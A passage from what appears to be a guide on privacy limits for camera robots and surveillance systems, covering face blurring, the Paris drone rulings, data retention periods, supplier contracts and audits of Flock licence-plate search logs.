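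Checking for faces that automatic blurring missed takes little work. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) ran a second face detector on 100,000 images from a huge set of web images whose makers had blurred faces automatically. Researchers then looked by hand at the 1,445 images where only the second detector had found a face, and 59.1% of them, about 850, contained a real one. An operator can do the same with a few thousand frames a month, though this won't find faces that both detectors miss.

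### What blurring leaves behind

How strongly a tool blurs faces matters as much as how many it finds. Buettner and colleagues tested whether face-recognition software could match blurred faces to the original pictures. With a light blur, it matched 49.8% of faces in their own recordings and 57.0% in the public dataset. With their strong blur, it matched 4.0% and 3.3%. They did not test software trained to reverse blurring. They cover number plates with solid white, which leaves nothing to reconstruct.

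Even when a face is perfectly hidden, the body is still visible. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested whether recognition software could match a person from the start to the end of each of 50 clips.

| Treatment | Matched by appearance | Matched by way of walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| Face replaced with an artificial one | 97.5% | 76.6% |
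| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Whole person replaced with an artificial one | 24.5% | 42.6% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face made no useful difference to the first column, because the software relied on clothes, hair and build. The test makes matching easier because people wear the same clothes throughout a clip. On a second set, filmed with a head-worn camera in a Vienna museum, the software matched only 29.4% of people whose images were unaltered. An employer who knows what each worker is wearing today still has an easier task than the software did.

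*MIRAGE* (2026), a design for smart glasses, warns that software that fails to recognise blurred people may succeed after training on blurred people, so a low match rate applies only to the software tested. Suppliers' scores are also hard to compare. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on hiding faces and found more than 60 datasets and 20 ways of measuring success. It also notes that face video can reveal a person's age, where they are looking and their heart rate, which software estimates from tiny changes in skin colour. Some methods that hide identity keep these signals on purpose.

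For the pavement survey, the grey shape is the best choice. The city needs to know that something blocked the path and how much room was left, and a grey shape shows both. A company that studies how pedestrians react to robots would lose most of the information it wants if it used grey shapes, so it has reason to prefer artificial people, but it needs to protect the results as personal data.

### The Paris police drones

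In spring 2020, police in Paris used drones to check that people obeyed the Covid lockdown. On 18 May the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, ordered them to stop. The state could resume the flights only if it issued a regulation authorising the data processing, after the privacy regulator had given its opinion, or if it used equipment that made it impossible to identify anyone, whatever the drones were used for.

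The Préfecture de police's note *Traitement des flux vidéo provenant des drones* (25 August 2020) presents automatic blurring as a temporary measure until there was a law on drones. Staff had started with a script based on articles from a programming website. The drone sent its video to a server, which blurred it and passed it on to the command room. Police used the system to watch demonstrations. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, went to court, but on 4 November a judge in Paris rejected its request because only blurred images reached the command room.

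The Conseil d'Etat (2020) overturned that decision on 22 December. It treated everything from the drone's camera through the blurring server to the screen as one operation. The images were personal data when the drone collected them, and blurring them later did not change that. The state therefore needed a legal text authorising the system, and had none. The judges ordered the police to stop using drones to watch gatherings until such a text existed. They added that the minister had not shown that police needed drones to keep such events safe.

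Three weeks later the privacy regulator, the CNIL, reprimanded the interior ministry over police drones in Paris and elsewhere. According to the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021), the pilot could still see unblurred video for safety, which the regulator accepted. Police had also recorded unblurred video for criminal investigations. The ministry conceded in a document that an engineer with full rights could reconfigure the system to show the unblurred stream, but called the work laborious. It argued that these engineers answered to a different command from the officers in the control room, and the regulator replied that both groups still worked for the same ministry.

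The ministry had also said that, for technical reasons, it could not blur the video on the drone itself. On-board blurring would have met several of the regulator's objections, but it might not have satisfied the Conseil d'Etat, whose reasoning starts at the moment of collection. It is safer for an EU operator to assume that blurring reduces the harm and may help a new use pass the compatibility test, but doesn't remove the need for a legal basis.

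Parliament then passed the missing law. On 20 January 2022 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the part that covered municipal police. According to Vie publique's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre*, the remaining rules cap the number of drones in each department and require a written authorisation that states the purpose and the area. A prefect may renew it only if drones are still the only way to achieve the purpose, and police may not run the images through facial recognition on another computer. The police could use drones again, but under limits that a court can check, which the blurring server had not provided.

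### Processing on the machine, and who holds the key

If the robot analyses its own video and sends only "crack, 3 cm, outside number 14", the clear pictures never have to leave it. San José's road camera pilot took a partial step by blurring personal information during collection, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. When a robot sends only text, staff who doubt a result can't look at the frame, and a remote driver still needs live video when the robot is stuck.

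Speed is another obstacle. FM-ANONYMIZE needs about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, so an hour of video at ten frames a second takes 30 hours. Lighter face detectors can run in real time, and *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system that finds, follows and blurs faces live on the recording device. An operator may have to choose between weaker blurring before anything is stored and stronger blurring afterwards, which leaves clear video in storage until it is processed. The operator can use both methods if only the weakly blurred video is stored and the stronger blurring is applied to that.

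Some designs hide people reversibly. *MIRAGE* runs on the device, covers each person before any app can save the picture, and encrypts the original. After authorisation, a trusted third party that never receives the video releases a key for one person and one stretch of time. This would come close to solving the problem in the missing man's case, because a court could unlock one figure on one afternoon and keep everyone else hidden. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) also recovers the original face well enough for software to recognise it.

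Reversible hiding still keeps the surplus data, and a future council or parliament could add to the reasons for releasing a key. A town that expects many genuine emergencies may accept this risk. For a crack survey, deleting the originals is simpler and means they cannot be released later.

### Remote access to home and walking robots

Limits that depend on software fail if an outsider can take control of the machine. In August 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke reported that somebody nearby could take over several vacuum and lawn-mowing robots made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, then access their cameras and microphones over the internet. Some models played a spoken warning while the camera was on, but an intruder could disable it. That year intruders shouted abuse at several American owners through their Ecovacs vacuums. The company blamed reused passwords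 for those intrusions and promised a security update.

In February 2026 a hobbyist who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller found he could also access about 7,000 robots belonging to other people, including live video from their homes. He told the company, which fixed the flaw. This was not function creep in itself, and it is separate from vacuum makers' own use of household images to train AI. But it shows that a camera in a home has more potential users than its owner knows about. A sliding cover over the lens blocks the view for all of them, and only somebody in the room can open it.

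The maker of a walking robot may be able to access the machine or its data. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a remote-access service installed at the factory on the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone with the right key could connect to a robot that was online, and Makris and Finisterre counted nearly 2,000 machines that had used the service. Later that year Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the security firm Alias Robotics examined Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot. They reported that it sent data from its sensors and internal services to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator.

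Robot makers have ordinary reasons to collect telemetry, the data a robot sends back to them. A supplier that sees joint temperatures rising can replace a motor before it fails. A site manager can allow this data out and block the rest by putting the robot on a separate network that permits only listed kinds of traffic to listed addresses. The site's own network staff then control the limit, and a log of blocked connections shows what the robot tried to send. Blocking the maker may also block security updates, which someone would then have to download and install by hand.

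## Deciding how long to keep recordings

A site manager who stops a robot from sending data to its maker still has the recordings on the site's own computers and has to decide when to delete them. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the retention period (the time between recording and deletion) depends on the task.

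### Why stored recordings attract new uses

Stored video can answer questions about people nobody was interested in when the robot passed them, while live video is useful only to somebody who already knows what to look for. If a city keeps a month of pavement video, its parking office can find out in minutes where a certain car stood last Tuesday. New software can also search old video, so a people-search tool installed in June works on recordings from May.

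Once the operator has deleted a recording, nobody can propose a new use for it, order the operator to hand it over or steal it from a server. Deletion also limits the damage from imperfect blurring. According to IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, a shorter retention period can reduce the risk of identifying someone a robot recorded by accident.

Suppose a company has 100 delivery robots that each pass 2,000 people a day, so together they record 200,000 appearances a day. If the company deletes every recording on time, the number of appearances it holds levels off at 200,000 times the retention period in days. The last column assumes that the company blurs faces with a tool that misses 3% of them, about the rate of the best tools in the street tests described earlier.

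| Retention period | Appearances held | Faces still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 600,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 days | 6 million | 180,000 |
| 90 days | 18 million | 540,000 |
| No deletion, after one year | 73 million and rising | 2.2 million and rising |

Keeping recordings longer captures more people and adds detail about those already recorded. A woman who passes a robot on her way to work each weekday appears about three times in the 72-hour store and about 21 times in the 30-day store. Three sightings reveal little about her, but 21 could show when she leaves home, which days she works and who walks with her.

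### Working out the period

The operator should first ask how soon somebody will notice what the recording is meant to capture. In the pavement survey, the software finds cracks the same day and staff check doubtful results on the next working day. Keeping video for 72 hours covers an ordinary weekend but not a long one, so the city might allow five days at Easter. After the check, staff need only the crack's position, its width, the date and a close-up of the paving with nobody in it. The repair crew can use this derived data for years, and the city can delete the video.

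Theft and vandalism usually come to light quickly too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states. Its *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a summary of guidance for anyone who runs video cameras, states that people can generally detect damage within one or two days, so keeping video for a few days is often enough. The regulators expect a stronger justification for longer periods, especially beyond 72 hours. A shopkeeper who would spot a broken window the same day may need only 24 hours, or a little more when the shop closes for a holiday.

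The regulators also consider "property protection" too vague a purpose, and suggest something like "preventing theft in the warehouse". Property always needs protection, so the vague purpose makes it impossible to work out how long to keep recordings. A warehouse manager who checks for theft by counting the stock every Friday can justify keeping video for about a week.

Injury claims are harder, because a man who trips over a delivery robot may not complain for weeks. The operator can deal with most of them by keeping only a short clip of each incident, such as the minute around any collision, hard stop or call to a remote worker. California similarly requires makers of self-driving cars to fit a device that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and to preserve that data for three years. An operator that must report accidents to a regulator can keep the clip and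 the report until the case closes.

Automatic clips miss some incidents. For example, someone may stumble while stepping aside for a robot that never touches him and detects nothing unusual. To decide how much longer to keep recordings for such cases, the operator can check how many days passed between past incidents and the complaints about them. Suppose 95 of last year's 100 complaints arrived within 10 days and another four within 30. Keeping recordings for 30 days instead of 10 would preserve the video for four more complaints a year, but the fleet in the example above would hold 4 million more appearances at any time. A phone number painted on each robot might bring those complaints in sooner.

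Operators should set a separate retention period for each purpose. If a company keeps all its video for as long as its slowest injury claim might take, it will hold years of street recordings when it needs only a few clips.

Short periods also have a disadvantage for bystanders, who may want to see what a machine recorded of them. If an organisation deletes its video after two days and a request arrives on the third, it can only tell the person that the footage has gone, as the EDPB accepts. London's Heathrow airport typically keeps video from its fixed cameras for 31 days, and its *Privacy notice CCTV* asks people to apply at least five working days before the period ends. One reason to notify people of a recording is so that they can ask for it in time. Sonoma County's inspectors must now give notice when a drone records a property.

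### What operators publish

Companies that run robots differ in how much they disclose about how long they keep recordings. Starship (2025), which runs delivery robots on pavements in several countries, publishes one retention period for recordings on the robot and another for images it uploads to its servers. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 October, lists only the factors that determine how long the company keeps robot recordings. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) also lists factors and gives no specific retention period for video.

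Knightscope, the supplier of Huntington Park's patrol robot, gives different retention periods for raw video and saved clips. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers data the company receives from its four-legged inspection robot. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* set a firm retention limit for the streetlight video that the council stopped in November 2026.

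| Operator, supplier or guidance | Stated period | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, delivery robots | At most 30 days on the robot, and 90 days for most images on servers | "A small minority" of data, for maps or further analysis |
| Serve Robotics, delivery robots | **None published** | Depends on legal claims, regulations and contracts with delivery partners |
| Waymo, robotaxis | **None published** for video | Depends on disputes, investigations, safety and product improvement, among other things |
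| Knightscope, patrol robots | At most 30 days for raw video on the robot | Clips linked to alerts, for the life of the contract |
| Boston Dynamics, inspection robots | Six months after upload for service logs it no longer needs | Performance measurements, for as long as it needs them |
| Sonoma County, inspection drones | 30 days | Images from an investigation, until 30 days after it closes |
| San Diego police, streetlight cameras | 13 days | Video that officers downloaded as evidence |
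| EDPB, guidance on video cameras | A few days is often enough | Video needed for a longer, justified purpose |

Two more delivery-robot companies do not publish how long they keep video. Coco (2022) tells the public that staff may view recordings later for safety, quality checks or maintenance. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Robot.com promises only to keep personal information for as long as necessary. A resident cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise. San Diego's streetlight system has a fixed limit, so anyone who finds a 14-day-old file in it can ask why it is still there.

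A published time limit can still leave people unsure how long recordings are kept. Starship's public help page, *What can we help you with?*, says high-resolution images generally stay on the robot for a "very short duration", while the company's policy allows up to 30 days on the robot. Both can be true, since 30 days is a maximum and Starship says it usually deletes recordings sooner. But a passer-by who reads only the help page would not expect some images to stay on a server for three months.

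Some purposes have no natural end. Uber's *Data collection*, which covers cars that film streets for self-driving research, limits storage to the time needed "to train and improve self-driving models". Engineers can always improve a model, so this limit may never take effect. Starship's maps raise the same problem, although a map that contains only kerbs and crossings is harmless to pedestrians.

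A company that doesn't publish how long it keeps recordings may still delete them quickly. It may worry that a thief could use the published period to work out how long the evidence will last, but this worry seems weak, since the thief cannot control how soon the police ask for the recordings. A more reasonable motive is wanting to adjust the period as its robots change, but the company could publish the current maximum and update it.

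### The yoga studio burglary

In January 2026 a robotaxi took a man to Hot 8 Yoga, a studio in San Francisco's Marina district, and idled outside while he went in. He came out within three minutes with an armful of men's activewear, put it in the boot and rode away. The car had 29 cameras, and booking it required an account and a credit card. The Independent's *Burglary suspect makes escape in self-driving Waymo* (2026) reports that Sergeant Tim Faye, the detective investigating, at first expected the technology to make the case easier to solve.

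Police served a search warrant on Waymo in April for the account details and the video. By then Waymo had deleted the recording from inside the car. It still had video from outside, but had blurred the faces. The account did not lead to the thief, and Faye said criminals often book with burner phones or stolen identities. In June the police still had no suspect.

Faye called it "disappointing" that the cabin video could not help. He has a point, because a camera facing the back seat for a whole ride is much more likely to record a face than a camera on the street. Detectives also tend to reach small burglaries late because they handle more serious cases first. Short retention periods can therefore hurt victims of minor crime more than victims of murder, because detectives will contact the company about a murder within days.

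Waymo records every passenger, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. To have the cabin video ready for a warrant three months later, it would have to keep every other passenger's video for three months too. In the example of the 100 delivery robots, that would mean holding 18 million appearances in case a detective needs one. Knutsson, in *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*, wrote that people want police to have useful evidence but probably do not want each self-driving car to become a rolling surveillance camera without clear limits. Waymo declined to comment to him on the burglary but said that it checks whether each police request is lawful and does not use facial recognition.

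To serve both interests, police can ask a company to preserve the recordings from one trip while they apply for a warrant, and the company can keep deleting the others. It is unclear from press reports whether San Francisco police made such a request before April. The case is weak evidence for longer retention if nobody asked in the first weeks, and stronger evidence if somebody asked and Waymo had already deleted the video.

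Waymo does not publish how long it keeps recordings, so the dates show only that the cabin video lasted less than four months. It may have disappeared at any time between the burglary and the warrant, and the dates do not show whether Waymo deleted it on a fixed schedule. San Diego's 13-day retention period or Knightscope's 30-day one would also have been too short to save the raw video.

It is also unclear what the cabin video would have shown. The studio's camera recorded a man in a light hooded sweatshirt with his face out of view, and he may have kept the hood up in the car.

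Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* reports that Waymo always blurs faces in its exterior video, but Waymo acknowledges in its privacy policy for Europe and Britain that data from its cars may include faces and number plates. According to Waymo's request form, people in Britain who ask to see exterior video of themselves get about 30 seconds of it, blurred. It is unclear from the burglary whether Waymo blurs the video when it saves it or blurs only the copies it releases. If it blurs the video when saving it, no warrant can recover the faces. If it blurs only the released copies, a court could ask for the originals for as long as Waymo keeps them.

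### How recordings outlive their deadline

Operators are sometimes unable to delete recordings they promised to delete. A common reason is a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material that may be evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. A hold on one robot's video of one accident does little harm, but holds can be much wider. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in a copyright case. The duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

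An operator cannot promise that no court will do this, but it can record who ordered each hold, which trips the hold covers and when somebody will review it. Without a review date, a hold can remain in force long after the lawsuit ends. Keeping recordings only briefly from the start also limits what a later hold can cover, although an operator that deletes material once it expects a lawsuit can face serious penalties.

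Exported copies are another weak point. San Diego's streetlight system had to delete its video within 13 days, but different rules covered video that an officer had downloaded as evidence. The exception makes sense, since a murder trial can take years to start, but it means that retention depends on how much officers download as well as on the 13-day limit. An officer who downloads a whole afternoon of video to find one person also keeps the footage of everyone else recorded that afternoon. The operator should export the shortest useful clip and give each copy its own deletion date. Otherwise copies can be forgotten, like the test database that the Hungarian provider Digi kept for almost 18 months.

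Backups lengthen the retention period without anyone deciding to. If the company with 100 robots deletes video after three days but copies its servers every night and keeps each copy for 90, a recording can survive for up to 93 days. Knightscope mentions sending backups to secure storage but gives a limit only for the raw video on the robot. The simplest solution is to leave raw video out of the backups, since losing three days of it in a server failure would rarely matter. The operator can also encrypt each day's video with a separate key and destroy the key at the deadline, which makes every copy unreadable. This works only if the keys are not in the same backup.

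Companies often keep clips and derived data longer than the video they came from. Knightscope's robots overwrite raw video within 30 days, but clips that the software links to an alert are kept for the life of the contract. The more often the software raises an alert, the more people end up in that long-term store. Suppose the 100 delivery robots save a clip of one passer-by in a hundred and the company keeps the clips for three years. After three years it would hold about 2.2 million appearances in clips, more than three times the number in the 72-hour store. A buyer who asks only how long the company keeps video would miss most of what it stores. The operator should set a retention period for each kind of derived data and delete any that identifies people once it has served its purpose.

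An operator can also lengthen the period later. Changing "3" to "30" on a settings page takes seconds, and bystanders won't notice. In San Diego, the council had to approve any such change to the police policy, and an administrator had to check monthly that the system had deleted its video. Starship, by contrast, reserves the right to change its privacy policy immediately by posting a new version. European law limits what Starship can do in Europe, but a city that relies on the published 30 days should write that period into its own agreement.

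In 2023 Serve Robotics told reporters that it "routinely deleted" its robots' camera feed unless there were compelling safety or security concerns, according to 404 Media's *Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*. The company's October 2026 notice lists training AI models and modelling human movement among the secondary purposes of robot data. Both purposes give the company a reason to keep recordings longer, but neither the 2023 statement nor the notice includes a number of days, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

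An operator with a published retention period can test whether deletion works. Staff can find the oldest recording in each place the company stores them and check that any file past its deadline has a written reason for being kept. This check is quick, but it relies on staff knowing every place to look. In a stricter test, an auditor stands in a robot's path on a known date, holding a numbered card, and asks for the recording the next day to confirm that the robot captured it. When the retention period has ended, the auditor asks the operator and the supplier to search the robot, the servers, the backups and the list of exports for any copy that the deletion missed.

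## Writing limits into contracts and checking access logs

An auditor can make a supplier search its servers for forgotten recordings only if the contract gives the operator that right. The supplier often stores the recordings and writes the software, but a city council's purpose statement does not bind the supplier unless the contract repeats the limits. In the EU, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, get permission before using a subcontractor, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. In much of the United States, an operator has only the protections it negotiates in the contract.

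### Eight terms for the pavement robot

| Subject | Term that keeps the survey to its purpose | What the supplier could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The city owns the recordings and everything computed from them | Keep the maps and statistics as its own property |
| Licence | The supplier may use the data only to run this survey, and only until the contract ends | Use the video to develop other products |
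| Access by default | Nobody can see the data until the city adds them in writing | Connect the city to a sharing network |
| New features | Every new function arrives switched off, with a description a councillor can understand | Add a people search in a routine update |
| Subcontractors | The city approves each one, and the same limits bind them all | Send video to another firm for checking |
| Audit | The city can get the complete access log and the current settings at any time | Offer a summary instead |
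| End of contract | The supplier deletes the data within 30 days, confirms this in writing and removes its equipment | Keep copies, or leave cameras in place |
| Sale of the supplier | The city hears beforehand and may leave without penalty, and the buyer takes on the same limits | Hand the data to an owner with other plans |

Networked number-plate cameras show how such terms work in practice. They are fixed to poles and aren't robots, but they raise the same questions about who holds the data and who can search it, and outsiders have examined their logs in unusual detail. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, also sells drones. It has contracts with an estimated 7,000 law-enforcement agencies, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). San Diego switched off its Flock readers in November 2026.

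### Clauses in real contracts

In one police contract, Flock Safety (2026) provides its services "solely for the awareness, prevention, and prosecution of crime", and for genuine investigations and evidence gathering. "Awareness" is vague enough that an officer who wonders why a certain car keeps visiting a house could use it to justify a search. The pavement robot's limit to cracks wider than 2 cm leaves much less room for interpretation.

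Owning the data can also give a customer less control than it expects. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, compared versions of Flock's standard terms and found that the February 2026 version made the customer the owner of the data but let Flock alone decide the "method, timing, format, and medium" of access. A city with that clause could own its records and still struggle to get them in a form that an auditor can search. Flock defended the new terms in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), maintaining that customers still own and control their data.

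Stanley also found that Flock had dropped the sentence "Flock does not own and shall not sell Customer Data". Six months later the company restored an explicit promise not to sell the data. Haley (2026), its chief legal officer, wrote in *Building on Trust* that Flock had never sold customer data. The new terms also treat unauthorised sharing as a breach of contract on its face, and remove a clause that let Flock give data to a government agency to prevent imminent harm. The customer now decides whether to share data in such cases, so it needs somebody on call at night.

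These changes reached some customers automatically. The City of Monroe, in Washington state, has a Flock order form that binds it to the terms on the company's website. Customers with a separate signed contract keep their old wording, whether it is better or worse. An operator that accepts web terms should at least save a dated copy and require the supplier to get the operator's agreement to any change.

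Large customers can negotiate their terms. The *Agreement for Flock Safety Platform* (2024) from Fort Bend County, Texas, accepts the supplier's standard documents only "subject to the changes herein". A supplier's answers to a procurement questionnaire are a poor substitute for such changes. Under Flock's August 2026 terms, customer questionnaires do not alter the agreement, so anything important in the answers has to go into the contract itself.

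Definitions deserve the closest reading. In drone terms held by the City of Everett, also in Washington, customer data excludes anything "processed by, resulting as an output of, or based on the usage of" Flock's services. The excluded data, which includes readings from the drone's radar and radio sensors, is classed as "Flock Drone IP". On a literal reading, the city owns the video but not what the software derives from it. Under similar terms, the pavement robot's supplier would own the crack map, and possibly a list of obstacles that includes tents.

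The Tulsa Police Department has published an agreement under which camera owners share their recordings with police through Flock. The owner grants Flock a "perpetual license" to copy, modify and distribute the recordings, among other things, "for purposes of providing Flock services". The stated purpose is a weak limit because Flock decides what services it provides, and the perpetual license outlasts the owner's participation.

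The Tulsa licence is also "non-transferable", which should stop Flock from passing it to another company. That may not help if somebody buys Flock itself, because Flock would still hold the licence. San Diego learned how much a change of ownership can matter when General Electric sold its streetlight technology to Ubicquia. A contract should therefore cover a change of owner as well as a transfer, and what happens to recordings if the supplier goes bankrupt.

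### What the Flock logs revealed

Each Flock customer has its own network of cameras and can open it to other agencies. The customer can download one log of searches by its own staff and another of searches by outsiders. Each row lists the user, the time, the plate, the stated reason and any case number, but not the result of the search.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights used these access logs for *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), requesting records from 48 agencies in Washington, where state law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. At least eight agencies opened their networks directly to the US Border Patrol during 2025. Border Patrol searches also appeared in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly agreed to them. Thousands of these searches took place between May and August, some with reasons as vague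 as "investigation" or "targeting".

Local officers also ran searches on behalf of federal agencies. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office gave "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as the reason for two searches that covered 89 networks. Officers elsewhere in the country ran thousands of similar searches that included cameras in Washington State.

The researchers could not establish how the Border Patrol got access to the networks of customers who had not invited it. Customers may have ticked a box for national sharing without realising what it did, or Flock may have given the agency access. In June 2025 the company's chief executive had called sharing "a local decision". In August, after reporters found similar searches in Colorado, Flock disclosed a pilot programme with the Border Patrol's parent agency and admitted that it had "communicated poorly". It then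 put federal users in a separate category so customers could recognise them.

The sharing settings did not reliably show which searches took place. Renton's police were listed as able to search 91 networks, yet some of their searches covered as many as 6,511. Renton, Lynnwood and Prosser listed no out-of-state organisations among those with access, but all three had immigration-related searches in their logs. An operator therefore has to compare its sharing list with its log, and some had never looked at the log. Sedro-Woolley turned down the researchers' request because it had never run the reports.

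San Francisco police audited searches of their Flock licence-plate camera data and in May 2026 found 299 improper ones over about a year, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Analysts in a regional intelligence network had run them for federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. Chief Derrick Lew cut off the intelligence centre whose access they had used. He said that immigration agencies had not directly accessed the data (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*). Flock replied that authorised users had run the searches, that its system had not failed, and that accountability had worked as designed because the logs let police catch the problem.

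Flock has a point, because nobody would have known without the log. But an earlier leak was far larger than these 299 searches. The San Francisco Standard newspaper found that police had let out-of-state agencies run 1.6 million searches of the city's data in 2024 and 2025. This broke state law, as the EFF and the ACLU complained to the city. One search can cover hundreds or thousands of networks, so the agencies weren't necessarily looking for San Francisco drivers each time. Still, the leak suggests that an open setting exposes far more data than individual users who bend the rules.

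In Atlanta, police reviewed all 115,578 plate searches made in 2026 up to the audit and flagged 79 for investigation. In September the police chief expected the results within 60 days. In November, 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) gave the same estimate and reported that the department had found the other 99.93% within policy. The chief said plate searches were connected to 62.2% of the city's homicides that year. Figures like that make police reluctant to narrow access. A department that audits itself has a reason to find few violations, so it should publish how it chose which searches to flag.

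### San Diego's open setting

San Diego's contract and its police policy both barred outside agencies from searching its plate data. But a wrong setting at startup let other California police forces search it from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) reports 12,914 outside searches, but its daily figures add up to 12,814, so the department seems to have made a subtraction error. State law allows California forces to share plate data with each other, so these searches broke the city's rules but not the state's.

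The harm was probably modest. Only seven cameras were working at the start and 41 at the end, and about half were repeat searches for the same plates. An internal audit found the setting around 17 January, and Flock corrected it the same day. In slides for a later presentation, the San Diego Police Department blamed "a Flock error at launch".

The city's surveillance ordinance requires the police to report unauthorised access every year, but the first annual report, submitted in February 2025, omitted the incident. Police described it in a memo to the council and the privacy board on 13 June 2025, almost 17 months after they had found it. They called the omission a mistake and revised the report. They also ordered quarterly audits, a record of what they share and why, and independent checks by another police unit.

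On 28 December, the log recorded 795 outside searches that covered San Diego's network, before any of its cameras had been switched on. Anyone who checked the log that evening could have turned off the setting that allowed these searches before the cameras photographed any cars. An operator can test for this problem before launch, and again after every software update, by asking a neighbouring agency to try a search.

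The contract alone did not prevent the error, partly because Flock was a subcontractor of Ubicquia, the city's main contractor. In November 2025 the privacy board wanted Flock itself to confirm in writing that it was following the city's policies and had not shared the data, according to *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City* (Figueroa, 2025). The police agreed to adopt or consider this and 36 other recommendations. A written statement is useful because a false one can give the city grounds to end the contract, but the city still has to check the settings.

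### How many searches to check

Comparing a search with its case file takes a person several minutes, so auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of all searches is improper and an auditor picks *n* at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being proper, so the chance that all of them are proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one improper search is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

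If 1 search in 1,000 is improper and the auditor checks 100, the chance of finding at least one improper search is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the auditor would find nothing and might report a clean result. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor must check *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) searches, which is 2,995 when *p* = 0.001.

| Share of searches that are improper | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
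|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,463 (searches flagged in Atlanta) | 7% | 4,382 |
| 1 in 20,000 (improper searches in San Francisco) | 0.5% | 59,914 |

Dividing 3 by the share of searches that are improper gives roughly the number of random searches an auditor must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one improper search. An auditor who checks 300 random searches and finds no problem can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are improper. A log of 100,000 searches could still contain almost 1,000 improper ones.

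The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search. If half of the improper searches look proper, the auditor needs about twice as many checks, or 5,990 instead of 2,995. The formula also assumes a random sample from a log much larger than the sample. A small town whose staff open the pavement robot's video 40 times a month should check all 40.

Random checks are good for estimating how common misuse is, but a poor way to catch a particular person. A computer can test every row for obvious signs, and the two methods work best together:

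1. Get the complete log from the supplier, with the current accounts, settings and outside agencies. The unit under audit should not choose the rows.
2. Search every row for missing or reused case numbers, off-duty use, words such as "ICE", and plates that belong to staff. In Fayetteville, Georgia, police fired three officers for allegedly looking up their own plates or those of people they knew, after an audit described by Abusaid and Rolfes (2026), in *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse*.
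3. Compare every outside organisation in the log with those the operator has approved.
4. Draw a random sample and read the case files. Check that the plate has something to do with the case, as well as that the case exists.
5. Publish how many searches the audit covered, how the auditor chose them and how many failed.

Volunteers can do the computer work of checking access logs. For *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, loaded logs that could exceed 25,000 searches a month into an ordinary database. The jury also graded the audits of 17 police agencies near San Francisco. Seven agencies had strong audits, four had partial ones, two had weak ones and four produced no audit reports. Of the 14 Flock contracts the jury saw, only Colma's had an addendum requiring the company to follow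 California's rules on plate data. State law applies either way, but the addendum also gives Colma a claim under its contract if the company breaks those rules.

Different audit methods make error rates hard to compare. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* lists more than 244,000 plate searches in 2025 and four suspected violations, or about one in 61,000, which is about one-fortieth of Atlanta's rate of flagged searches. San Diego's officers may have been more careful, but the sergeant who ran the weekly audits mainly checked that each search had a valid, current case number and looked into numbers that several people had used. An officer who typed the number of a real, open case while looking for an ex-girlfriend's car could pass that check.

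### What a log cannot show

A log records the reason a user typed, which may be false or mean almost nothing. The San Mateo jury found that 13.1% of the outside searches in one agency's 2025 log had only "Investigation" as the reason. Even a more specific reason such as "Warrant" can mislead, because it may refer to a California judge's order or to an administrative warrant from immigration officials, which a California officer may not be allowed to help enforce.

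In December 2025 Flock added a menu of offence types to its search page, and in California it disabled the categories that conflict with the state's limits on immigration work. The menu makes logs easier to sort, but it may make some misuse harder to find. Reporters first discovered that local police were running searches on behalf of immigration agents because officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason. An officer can now pick a permitted offence for the same kind of search, and the log entry will look ordinary.

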